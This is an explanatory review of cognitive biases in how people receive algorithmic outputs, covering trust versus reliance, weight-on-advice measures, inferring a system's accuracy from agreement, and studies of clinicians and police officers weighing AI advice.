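# Cognitive biases in how people receive algorithmic outputs

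## What happens between an algorithm's output and a person's decision

Algorithms now supply information for many decisions that people make. An algorithmic output is any result a system shows a person, such as a label, a score, an alert, a ranked list, a recommendation or a written answer. Intensive care physicians see predicted chances of survival, university staff see forecasts of which students will drop out, and members of the public ask symptom checkers and chatbots about their health. The person usually makes the final decision, and organisations often rely on that person to catch the system's mistakes. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from sound judgment, and several affect how people read, check and use algorithmic outputs.

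In a hypothetical case, a general practitioner sees a 58-year-old man who complains of tiredness and has lost weight. Her practice has a risk calculator, a program that turns age, symptoms and test results into a percentage chance of cancer and raises an alert above a certain level. From the consultation, she estimates the chance at 10%. The calculator shows 30% and raises an alert. She has to decide whether to refer him to a specialist.

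The clinician affects the outcome at five points. She chooses what to ask, such as which symptoms to enter or, with a chatbot, whether to type "what could explain this?" or "could this be depression?" She forms a first judgment, often before she sees any result. She interprets the output, and a score of 30% may strike her as alarming or as a sign that the patient is probably fine. She decides whether to check it, for instance by ordering a blood test or looking at which entries most affected the score. Finally, she decides whether to refer the patient or send him home.

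An error at one step can cause another at the next. If the doctor has already settled on depression and leaves out the weight loss, the calculator returns a lower figure, which then seems to support that diagnosis. Whether someone checks the result also depends on the result itself. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier evidence that people who agree with a system's conclusion may scrutinise its reasoning less.

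### Outputs against the truth

A false positive occurs when the system flags a patient who does not have the disease, and a false negative occurs when it fails to flag a patient who does. The number of each that a doctor encounters depends on the quality of the system and on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the condition is present.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a well-known example from breast cancer screening, and its figures will serve for the calculator too. The test flags 80% of the people who have cancer, it correctly leaves alone 90% of those who do not, and the base rate is 1%. For 1,000 patients this gives:

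| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 true positives | 99 false positives | 107 |
| No alert | 2 false negatives | 891 true negatives | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Because far more patients are healthy than ill, false alarms outnumber correct alerts by about twelve to one. Only about 7% of flagged patients have cancer (the positive predictive value), so an alert alone is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the calculator's percentages are accurate, the man's score of 30% means his risk is well above that of the typical flagged patient, and a doctor who looks only at the alert misses this.

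The table describes the calculator's output before anyone has acted on it, and the harm from an error depends on what the doctor does with that output. A false positive does little harm if she recognises it, and a false negative does none if she refers the patient anyway.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a system's outputs are accurate and fit to act on. Reliance is how far the person's final decision follows the output. A good deal of research has gone into separating the two. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how operators use machines, places trust partway along a chain in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to behaviour. Workload, lack of time, the effort of engaging the system and the operator's confidence in her own skill can all break the chain.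 A doctor may trust the calculator but rarely open it because the data entry takes too long. She may also doubt it but follow it anyway, because ignoring an alert would be hard to defend if the patient turned out to be ill.

Studies have also measured a gap between how much people say they trust an algorithm and how much they follow it. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, asked 32 physicians in Vienna to rate critically ill patients' chances of survival before and after seeing a software estimate. The physicians gave the software a median trust score of 4 out of 10, yet in the median case they moved a third of the way towards its estimate. Those who reported more trust tended to move further. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found only a weak correlation between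 reported trust and behaviour among 300 people playing the role of staff in a student support office. Asking people about their trust is therefore a poor substitute for recording what they decide.

People can over-rely on an algorithm by following outputs that are wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting outputs that are right. Lee and See give an industrial example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the controllers' benefit.

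Over-reliance means following wrong outputs and under-reliance means rejecting right ones, so neither term describes how much a person uses a system overall. A doctor who follows every output of a calculator that is right 95% of the time over-relies in 5% of cases and never under-relies. A colleague who follows it half the time at random does some of each. The goal is appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), following earlier work, defines as the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones and act on the difference. This is harder to assess with chatbots. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that a written answer can be partly correct, and that questions about relationships or life choices may have no agreed standard of correctness.

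### Measuring reliance: judgment, advice, judgment

To see how an output affects a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. They usually ask participants for a judgment twice, before and after giving them advice from a person or an algorithm. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system, and *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* credits it to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. Raees and Papangelis found it or a close variant in 20 of the 22 studies of AI advice they reviewed.

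When the judgments are numbers, one can calculate the weight on advice, meaning how far the person moved from the first judgment towards the advice. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, who studied pathologists estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, use this formula:

weight on advice = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − advice|)

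The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts, not its direction. Suppose the doctor starts at 10%, sees the calculator's 30%, and settles on 15%. She has moved 5 points and remains 15 points short of the advice, so the weight is 5 / (5 + 15) = 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean that she had kept her original estimate, 0.5 that she had weighted the two figures equally, and 1 that she had adopted the calculator's figure.

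*Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) sets out a more common version, which divides the movement by the original gap: (final − first) / (advice − first). Both versions give 0.25 here, and they differ only when the final judgment falls outside the range between the first judgment and the advice. If the alert annoys the doctor and she lowers her estimate to 5%, the common version gives −0.25, which researchers such as Laxar and colleagues would set to 0. The version with the absolute value bars gives 5 / (5 + 25), or about 0.17, which looks like mild acceptance although she moved away from the advice. Where such reactions are frequent, results from the two formulas are not directly comparable.

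An average weight can also hide different responses to advice. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, found that general practitioners using a real cancer risk calculator gave it, on average, the same weight as their own judgment. That average of 0.5 could come from doctors who all split the difference, or from a group in which half ignored the calculator and half copied it. The Viennese physicians showed a mixture, keeping their original estimate in 30% of cases and giving the advice a median weight of one half in the rest. The weight also doesn't show whether a doctor was right to change an estimate. A weight of 0.25 is too low if the calculator's 30% was the better estimate and too high if the doctor's 10% was.

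When people choose between named options, such as refer or wait, researchers cannot measure how far an answer moves toward the system's. Instead, they count how often people switch to the system's answer after first choosing another (the switch rate), or how often the final answer matches the system's (the agreement rate). The agreement rate is the weaker measure because it includes cases where the person would have given that answer anyway.

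In many workplaces the output is on the screen before the person has formed a view, but the experiment makes participants commit to a judgment first. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, draw on a review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson to list firm prior commitment among the conditions that make people cling to a belief. Asking for a first judgment may therefore change the behaviour under study. Spillner and colleagues report that the few direct comparisons with a one-step arrangement have produced conflicting results.

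### When the person and the system already agree

If the calculator had shown 10%, the same as the doctor's own estimate, and she had kept that figure, both differences in the formula would be zero, and 0 divided by 0 is undefined. If she had moved to 12%, the formula would give 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5, but any other change would also give 0.5, so the result carries no information.

The doctor may have taken the calculator's figure as proof that she was right and stopped thinking, or she may not have looked at it. We can't tell which from her final judgment, because it is 10% either way. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of advice-taking among patients with schizophrenia, excludes such ties for this reason. Laxar and colleagues dropped 72 of their 1,888 ratings because the physician's estimates before and after the advice both matched it.

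A person's first answer rarely matches the system's exactly when the answer is a percentage, but matches are common when there are only two options, because a doctor and a system that are each usually right will usually agree. Von Felten and colleagues state that one cannot infer reliance when the first decision and the advice coincide. The scheme they use covers only disagreements and has four outcomes. A person whose first answer was right may keep it or switch to the wrong advice, and a person whose first answer was wrong may accept the correct advice or reject it.

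When there is no first judgment to use as a baseline, some researchers compare people who saw the advice with a control group who did not. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this for some of its data. But where the whole control group already agrees with the AI, the advice cannot increase agreement, so the method gives an acceptance rate of zero.

The standard measures therefore miss a large share of ordinary cases, including those in which false confirmation can occur, where a person and the system make the same error and the person's error grows stronger. Agreement gives some reason to think that both are right, depending on how accurate each is and whether they tend to err together, so it is hard to say when added confidence is a mistake. Researchers studying confirming results have to look for other signs, such as a rise in confidence, a shorter decision time or a search for evidence that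 ends early. In the experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, people changed their diagnosis in only 1.2% of trials after the AI had confirmed it, which is about as low as one would expect if they had ignored the AI completely. The rise in their confidence ratings after confirmation is more informative.

Asking people whether an algorithm's output influenced their decision does not settle whether it did. The clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* sometimes said that a piece of AI information had reassured them about a plan they already had, but in many other cases they agreed with the information and said it had not influenced them. They may have been right, but their decisions alone could not confirm it.

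### Four biases and a reluctance

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, accept and give more weight to information that fits what one already believes. It can begin before the algorithm produces an output and continue afterward. A doctor who already suspects depression may enter only the symptoms that fit it, then accept a low cancer score but question a high one.

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by presenting the same information differently. "A 30% chance of cancer" and "a 70% chance of no cancer" describe the same risk, yet a doctor may refer the patient after reading one and wait after reading the other.

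Automation bias means using an automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong output, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert.

Automation complacency means checking a system less than its failures warrant, typically after it has worked well for a long time. A doctor who checked every score in her first month with a clinical calculator may rarely check one a year later.

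When the calculator contradicts the doctor, confirmation bias favours her first view and automation bias favours the calculator's output. When it agrees with her, both biases favour keeping that view, so an observer cannot tell from her decision which one influenced it. Automation bias also overlaps with complacency. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude that attention is central to both, and that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

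People also reject good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to the preference for a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. In their experiments, people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake, and many rejected the algorithm even after seeing it perform better. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that someone who does not rely too much on a system may simply be using it well, so the absence of automation bias is not enough to show aversion.

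Not every rejected output is a sign of algorithm aversion. Pálfi and colleagues note that people discount advice from both humans and algorithms, especially when it contradicts their own view. A doctor who gives the calculator a weight of 0.25 may give an equally accurate colleague the same weight, in which case her reluctance is not specific to algorithms.

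## Why people infer accuracy from agreement

How much weight the doctor should give her cancer calculator depends on its accuracy. The direct way to check this is to compare its past outputs with what turned out to be true, as one can with a pregnancy test. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) call this outcome-based updating in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*.

People often learn the outcome late or not at all. A doctor hears what the specialist found in the patients she referred, but she may not learn what happened to those she sent home. Lu and Yin (2021) give other examples in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. A college cannot observe how an applicant it rejected would have done, and it takes years to learn whether a long-term investment was good.

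The doctor still knows whether the output in each case matched her own answer and how sure she was of that answer. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people use both facts to judge an adviser. Judging a source by one's own beliefs is called belief-based updating. Von Sydow and colleagues cite Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, as evidence that people do it.

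### What an agreement rate reveals

Suppose the doctor and a system answer the same series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether to refer each patient. She is right with probability a and the system with probability b. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the system is no more likely to be wrong on the cases she gets wrong than on the others. They agree when both are right, which has probability ab, and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − b), because with only two options two wrong answers must be the same. The expected agreement rate is therefore:

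A = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a doctor answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and her errors are independent of a system's, she will agree with a system that is right 90% of the time on 66% of cases (63% where both are right and 3% where both are wrong). She will agree with a system that is right 60% of the time on only 54% (42% and 12%). Because she agrees more often with the better system, she can rank the two without learning any of the correct answers.

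But the differences are small. The formula can be rewritten as A = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)b, which for this doctor is 0.3 + 0.4b. Ten extra points of accuracy in the system therefore add only four points of agreement. They add one point for a doctor who is right 55% of the time, and none for someone who guesses, since a coin toss agrees with every system half the time. This is why people who are poor at a task are also poor at telling good advisers from bad ones.

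A raw count of agreements also understates the system's accuracy, because the doctor's own mistakes show up as disagreements. If she knows her own accuracy is 70%, she can correct for this. An agreement rate of 66% then implies a system accuracy of (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 90%.

For a person who does better than chance, agreement with an independent system is highest when the system is always right (b = 1), and the agreement rate A then equals her own accuracy a. She should therefore not expect to agree with an independent system more often than she is right. If our doctor, who is right 70% of the time, agrees with a system on 85% of cases, its errors probably overlap with hers.

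The doctor could easily miss this sign. Over 20 cases, a perfect and independent system would agree with her 16 times or more about a quarter of the time by luck. She also has to know her own accuracy. If she believes she is right 90% of the time, an agreement rate of 85% will not seem odd to her.

Agreement is also harder to interpret when some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose the doctor is right on 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and a system with 80% overall accuracy is right on 100% and 60%. If half the cases are easy, they agree on 70% of all cases, while the formula applied to their overall accuracies gives 62%. Difficulty alone can't raise agreement above the doctor's own accuracy unless she does worse than a coin toss on some cases, but it can make a mediocre system hard to distinguish from better ones.

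### When the system shares the user's errors

If a system is right 70% of the time and wrong on exactly the cases a doctor gets wrong, it agrees with her every time.

| System | Accuracy | Agreement with a user who is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 60% | 54% |
| Independent errors | 90% | 66% |
| No errors | 100% | 70% |
| The same errors as the user | 70% | 100% |

Someone who chose a system by counting agreements would pick one that makes all the same mistakes they do over one that never makes a mistake. Complete overlap in errors is an extreme case, but some overlap is common. Pescetelli and Yeung point out that it arises whenever two parties work from the same incomplete information or have the same leanings. If a patient's record omits weight loss, a doctor and a calculator that both use the record will tend to go wrong together. So will a doctor and a system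 that learned from other doctors' diagnoses.

Overlap in errors also changes how much a single agreement should raise confidence. Suppose the doctor is right 70% of the time and an independent system 80%. In 100 cases, both are right in 56 and both are wrong in 6, so when they agree she is right in 56 out of 62, or about 90%, and has good reason to be more confident. When they disagree, she is right in only 14 out of 38 and would do better to switch. If the system instead makes the same errors she does, agreement leaves her chance of being right at 70%, but it looks the same to her as agreement from an independent system.

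### Weighting agreements by confidence

Pescetelli and Yeung think that people weight each agreement or disagreement by their confidence in their own answer, rather than counting all agreements equally. The researchers call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. If the doctor is 80% sure of an answer and the system contradicts her, then by her own estimate there is a 20% chance that the system is right. If she is only 55% sure, the chance is 45%. A contradiction should therefore reduce her trust in the system more when she finds the case clear than when she finds it doubtful.

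Giving more weight to agreement on cases where a doctor is confident has an advantage over counting all agreements equally. On cases where she is almost certain, and almost always right, the agreement rate is close to the system's accuracy. She can then discover that the system is more accurate than she is, which a plain count would not show her. But her confidence has to track her accuracy, and a system that does well on her clear cases may do much worse on the doubtful ones, where she needs it most.

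To test the idea, the two researchers flashed two boxes of dots on a screen for 160 milliseconds and asked participants which box held more dots and how sure they were. Participants then saw a photograph of an adviser, heard a recorded voice give that adviser's opinion, and answered again. The computer adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

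In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants' errors. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Within each pair, one was always right when she sounded sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to accuracy. The more accurate advisers and those whose confidence was informative influenced participants more. The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups with and without feedback. The results were less clear for what participants said about whom they trusted. In the group without feedback, their answers favored the same advisers, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance. With only 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of feedback.

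The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated accuracy from agreement. After a participant answered, the computer generated each adviser's answer, controlling how often that adviser agreed with right and with wrong answers. One adviser agreed with about 79% of a participant's right answers and 83% of the wrong ones. The last column below, calculated from these rates, shows how likely participants were to be right once an adviser had agreed with them, starting from a 70% chance of being right.

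| Adviser | Accuracy | Agreement with participant | Participant right, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often agrees | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| Accurate, agrees less | 80% | 60% | 92% |
| Inaccurate, often agrees | 60% | 80% | 69% |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 60% | 60% | 75% |

The third adviser agrees more readily with errors than with correct answers, so her agreement is very weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Yet participants without feedback said they trusted the advisers who often agreed with them, and their ratings showed no effect of accuracy. Accurate advisers did influence these participants' answers more, but agreement had a larger effect. With feedback, accuracy had the larger effect on trust, though agreement still raised it, even between equally accurate advisers.

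In a third experiment, with 48 people in the analysis, the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, but differed in when they agreed. One agreed mostly with correct answers the participant was sure of, another mostly with correct answers the participant was unsure of, and a third agreed at the same rate regardless of the participant's confidence. Without feedback, participants trusted the first adviser most, as the heuristic predicts, although the difference between the first and second was not statistically reliable. With feedback, they trusted the second more than the first. This is sensible, because support for a correct answer a person might have abandoned is more useful than support for one they were already sure of.

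### The same test with machine advice

The advisers in these experiments had human faces and voices. Lu and Yin asked whether people judge machine-learning models the same way. Their participants, online workers in the United States, read profiles from real speed-dating events and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They made a prediction before seeing a model's answer and another afterward.

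In the first experiment, 301 people worked through 20 cases on which a pilot group had felt confident and had mostly given the same answer, right or wrong. The researchers wrote predictions for three models that matched the majority's answer on 40%, 70% and 100% of these cases. They balanced each disagreement on a case the majority got right with one on a case the majority got wrong, so all three models were 70% accurate. Participants received no feedback. They then did ten harder cases, on which all three models made identical predictions.

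On those ten cases, people whose model had always agreed with the majority switched to its answer more often than people whose model had agreed with the majority on 40% of cases. The difference was about half a standard deviation. The first group relied on the model more both when it was right, which reduced under-reliance, and when it was wrong, which increased over-reliance. They also thought their model was more accurate, more competent and easier to understand.

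In the second experiment, the researchers added accuracy feedback. After the first 20 cases, they told 466 new participants their model's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%. The model had agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% of cases. Once people knew the accuracy, they relied more on the better model, and past agreement no longer significantly affected their reliance. Among those with the 80% accurate model, people who had often agreed with it still rated it as more competent and reliable, but they followed it slightly less, if anything.

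Lu and Yin suggest that people began to doubt themselves when they learned that a model they had often disagreed with was good. Such doubt is reasonable under the agreement formula, which is symmetric in a and b, so someone who knows the system's accuracy can solve for her own. If b is 80%, a user who agrees with the system 80% of the time would conclude that she is always right, and one who agrees 50% of the time would conclude that she is guessing. Both conclusions would have been wrong here, because the majority answer was right on 70% of the cases in every group. The researchers had arranged the errors so that they were not independent, which participants could not have known.

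The third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed and when they disagreed with the model. Disagreement on cases they felt sure about reduced their reliance on the model, but not if they had agreed with it mostly on doubtful cases. This is more complicated than the heuristic predicts, perhaps because people were judging themselves as well as the model. Those who had worked on doubtful cases rated their own accuracy lower too, and reliance followed the gap between their ratings of the model and of themselves. This result is less secure than the others because the researchers analysed only 308 of 402 participants. They chose them by how often they had agreed with the model, to equalise agreement across the groups, and this weakens the protection that random assignment gives.

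A later experiment found a much smaller effect on reliance. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again within three years. Homophily is the tendency to favour those who resemble oneself, which here meant those who gave the same answers. The researchers used two real models that were equally accurate overall but disagreed on some hard cases. By switching between them, they made the algorithm match each participant on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. Some participants learned after each case whether the defendant had been rearrested. The analysis covered 493 people and excluded 369 others who failed attention checks.

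Agreement had little or no effect on how far people followed the algorithm in a second round of cases. The main exception was among people without feedback, who followed it more after five matches than after one, though this was clear only on the hard cases. Agreement did make people more confident in their own predictions, but only when they had no feedback. Going from one match to five raised their confidence by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and going from five to nine raised it by a further 0.17, though this second result was weaker. The level of agreement was assigned at random, so the more confident people were no more skilled than the rest, which makes their added confidence a mild form of false confirmation.

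The difference from Lu and Yin's first experiment may come from the choice of cases. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on hard cases, where participants were right only 45% of the time. At that rate, agreement is almost no evidence of a system's accuracy, so participants who sensed this had no reason to change how much they relied on the algorithm. They may also have needed agreement less because they already had direct information about the algorithm's quality. They were told at the outset that it was well calibrated, meaning that its percentages matched how often defendants were actually rearrested, and they saw a percentage for each case.

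### Bias or sound inference

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) showed in *Media Bias and Reputation* that even a perfectly rational reader would trust a source because it agrees with her, though this looks like confirmation bias. Their reader is Bayesian, meaning she revises her beliefs by the rules of probability, and she does not know how good a newspaper is. Good newspapers usually report the truth, and she thinks her present beliefs are more likely true than false, so a report that fits those beliefs is evidence that the newspaper is good.

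The philosopher Erik Olsson has given this reasoning a precise form, which von Sydow and colleagues use. The person considers various levels of accuracy x that the source might have and gives each a weight according to how plausible she finds it. When the source asserts something she believes with probability p, she multiplies the weight on each level by

xp + (1 − x)(1 − p)

and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. This is the agreement formula again, with her confidence p in place of her accuracy.

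Suppose a woman is 80% sure that her rash is an allergy. She asks a chatbot, which she thinks is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or only 50%. Given her beliefs, a chatbot of the better kind has a 74% chance of confirming the allergy, and one of the worse kind has a 50% chance. Confirmation therefore raises the probability that she has the better chatbot from 50% to 60%. The chances of contradiction are 26% and 50%, so contradiction lowers that probability to 34%. Her confidence that the rash is an allergy rises to 90% after confirmation and falls to 63% after contradiction. She can reasonably trust the chatbot less for contradicting her, even while she treats its answer as evidence against the allergy.

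A true confirmation bias would look different. *Conservative Updating* (Kovach, 2021) describes a person whose new belief is a mixture of her old belief and the one Bayes' rule prescribes. She shows confirmation bias if she gives the old belief more weight when the news goes against it. In one of the paper's examples, a belief starts at 62.5% and should rise to 80% after one signal or fall to 33% after the other. Someone who fully accepts the welcome signal but moves only halfway after the unwelcome one would end at 80% or 48%. Doubts about the source cannot explain her response, because she knows exactly how reliable the signals are.

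The best way to tell whether people rationally infer accuracy from agreement or are biased towards sources that agree with them is to see what they do when they know how accurate a source is. A rational person would then stop using agreement to judge accuracy, while a biased one would still prefer the source that agrees. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, agreement no longer affected reliance once people knew the overall accuracy, which favours the rational account. In Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, agreement still increased trust despite feedback, and the paper names confirmation bias as a possible explanation. However, participants had to work out each adviser's accuracy from hundreds of feedback tones, and may have relied on agreement because they were still unsure. This evidence suggests that most of the effect is inference, perhaps with some bias. The participants were mainly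 volunteers in Oxford and online workers, and professionals with years of experience may behave differently.

### Where the inference goes wrong

The Bayesian defence holds only if the person's errors are independent of the source's, or if she knows how far they overlap and allows for it. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) models what happens when she gets this wrong. The people in the model learn about a long series of factual questions, such as how well masks prevent disease, and compare each source's reports with their own reasoning. They know their reasoning is imprecise but assume it is unbiased. If that assumption is correct and they know how accurate their reasoning is, their trust settles at the right level. If their reasoning leans even slightly to one side, they can come to trust an unreliable source with the same leaning more than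 an accurate, neutral one. They can also become overconfident in their own judgment.

The distortion is greatest for people whose own reasoning is poor, as the agreement formula illustrates. A user who is right 55% of the time agrees with an independent 70% accurate system on 52% of cases. If a few shared errors raise that rate to 54% and she still assumes independence, she will infer that the system is 90% accurate. For a user who is right 70% of the time, the same two-point increase would raise the inferred accuracy only from 70% to 75%. Seeing more cases would correct an error caused by luck, but not this one, because the agreement rate would stay at about 54%.

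Gentzkow and colleagues find that consulting more sources may not help and can even make the problem worse, because a person who sees every source still judges them all by the same faulty standard.

The calculation can also be circular. In the chatbot example, confirmation made the woman surer of both the allergy and the chatbot. If she asks again and treats the second confirmation as new evidence, she gives it more weight than the first, and her confidence in the allergy rises from 90% to about 96%. But a chatbot that was wrong the first time may repeat its error, so the second answer may add no evidence.

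Computer simulations suggest that revising trust in this way often helps little. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compared simulated people who adjusted their trust in a source with others who kept it fixed. After ten pieces of evidence, the two groups did about equally well, though the adjusters did slightly worse when the source was reliable. The adjusters did somewhat better than the others if they started with some knowledge of how likely the claim was to be true.

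Von Sydow and colleagues then let groups of 50 simulated people exchange views. Those who adjusted their trust approached the truth faster at first, but when the evidence was right only 66% of the time, those with fixed trust overtook them. In some runs the group split into lasting camps, even though the simulated people had no desire to be proved right. Members of one camp came to consider the other so unreliable that they treated its claims as evidence for the opposite.

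Independent evidence about the truth can keep people from inferring accuracy from agreement. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict that newspapers will slant their reports less towards readers' beliefs when readers receive such evidence. In Lu and Yin's experiment, people stopped basing their reliance on a model on whether it agreed with them once they saw a single accuracy figure. However, an overall figure does not show when a person and the model agreed on a wrong answer.

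Occasional feedback may also be too little to correct people's leanings if they choose whom to consult. Pescetelli and Yeung simulated two groups with opposite leanings and varied how often members learned the right answer after a decision. When members picked advisers at random, both groups lost their leanings over time, even without feedback. When members picked the advisers they trusted most, some of the leaning could remain even with feedback on 80% of decisions. With feedback on fewer than about 40%, the groups could end up further apart than they started.

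## How professionals treat advice that confirms or contradicts them

A doctor who judges a system partly by how often it agrees with her may also treat a single output differently depending on whether it fits her first opinion. When the output contradicts her, automation bias would lead her to follow it, while confirmation bias would lead her to set it aside.

A doctor who keeps her first opinion after an algorithm contradicts it is not necessarily showing confirmation bias, because she would also keep it if she ignored the algorithm completely. To demonstrate confirmation bias, an experiment must show that people give advice extra weight because it agrees with them, and that this extra weight is more than the agreement justifies as evidence.

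### Trust in advice that fits a first opinion

*Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) tested mental health professionals and psychology students who knew how to assess patients and decide how urgently they need care. Participants made a preliminary diagnosis from a written case and then saw advice from a mock AI system. They trusted the advice more, and were more inclined to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that contradicted their diagnosis.

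The acceptance result is weak evidence of bias, because participants reported how likely they were to accept the advice, and anyone who stands by a diagnosis will accept advice that repeats it. A rational person who infers accuracy from agreement would also produce the trust result. The experts' scepticism could be reasonable if they were usually right, but participants rated their own expertise, and overconfident people would respond in the same way.

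*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested the two biases against each other in an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three scenarios in which suspects were fleeing a crime, and a mock AI system recommended one of two places to go. The researchers had interviewed other officers to learn which place police would normally choose. For example, robbers who attack a cash machine nearly always escape by motorway in a fast car, so officers would expect to wait near the motorway. The system recommended the expected place in some cases and the other place in the rest.

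Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. The average was 5.25 when the recommendation fitted professional judgment and 4.87 when it did not. Officers therefore trusted unexpected recommendations only a little less, and 4.87 is still well above the middle of the scale, so Selten and colleagues overstate the result when they write that officers "only trust AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought". The trust scale also included an item on whether the AI had given a correct recommendation, which an officer who preferred the other place would score low whatever she thought of the system.

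The effect on decisions appears to be smaller still. In Selten and colleagues' analysis, each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation, so a gap of 0.38 points would raise the odds by only about 10%. They did not report how often officers followed expected and unexpected recommendations, which would have been a more direct test. They also did not ask each officer for a first choice, so some officers they counted as contradicted may have agreed with the system. This would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

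### Keeping or changing a diagnosis

Two medical studies recorded each person's own answer before showing them advice. Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 11 physicians from three Swedish hospitals which of ten young children would have repeated ear infections. The physicians judged from facts such as earlier infections, siblings and breastfeeding. They could change their answers after seeing an AI prediction, and again after seeing how much each fact counted in it. Rosenbacke told them that the algorithm was validated and met national guidelines, but had arranged for it to be right about only six of the ten children.

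The physicians were right in 55 of their 110 first answers. In 31 cases the physician was wrong and the AI right, and nine of those physicians switched when they saw the prediction. In 20 cases the physician was right and the AI wrong, and the number of right answers fell by six. When the AI contradicted them, the physicians therefore kept their first answer about seven times in ten, whether or not the AI was right.

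In the remaining 24 errors, the physician and the AI were both wrong, and almost no physicians reconsidered. Rosenbacke calls these false confirmations and states that they made up over two-thirds of all errors, but the thesis's own accuracy figures do not support this. The physicians made 52 errors after seeing the AI's predictions, so these 24 were a little under half. The claim comes close only if one counts all 33 cases in which the AI was wrong among the 47 errors that remained after the last step. But those 33 include physicians who started with the right answer and abandoned it after seeing the AI's prediction.

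The physicians had made all 24 shared errors before they saw any advice, and they would have kept every one if they had ignored the AI. The count shows that the AI failed to correct these errors, but not that it reinforced them. Testing for reinforcement would require knowing how often physicians change their minds on a second look without advice. Rosenbacke's interviews provide more direct evidence. The physicians thought aloud as they worked, and they tended not to look for further information when the AI agreed with them.

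Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, analysed a larger set of 1,508 decisions by 109 clinicians on whether a skin lesion was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The clinicians first judged each lesion without help and then, at least two weeks later, with advice and explanations from an AI system.

| Clinician's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Clinician changed answer |
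|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 853 | 7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 150 | 13% |
| Right | Wrong | 146 | 44% |
| Wrong | Right | 359 | 55% |

The clinicians changed 52% of the answers that the AI contradicted and 8% of those it confirmed. Some of the changes after confirmation are probably due to chance, since people do not always give the same answer to the same picture two weeks apart. The clinicians switched somewhat more often when contradicting advice was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

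The clinicians' accuracy rose from 66% to 73% with the AI's advice, but the AI alone was right 80% of the time. They would have done better on average by always following it, even though they gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 64 cases. The same group both under-relied and over-relied on the AI in the same task. Of the 413 errors that remained, 131, or about a third, were errors that the clinicians shared with the AI and kept.

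The clinicians and the AI were also wrong on the same cases more often than they would have been if their errors were unrelated. The AI was wrong on 29% of the cases that clinicians got wrong and only 15% of those they got right, perhaps because some lesions are hard for both. Wies and colleagues describe the two sets of errors as independent because the clinicians gave their first diagnosis without advice, but that rules out only the AI's influence on the clinicians.

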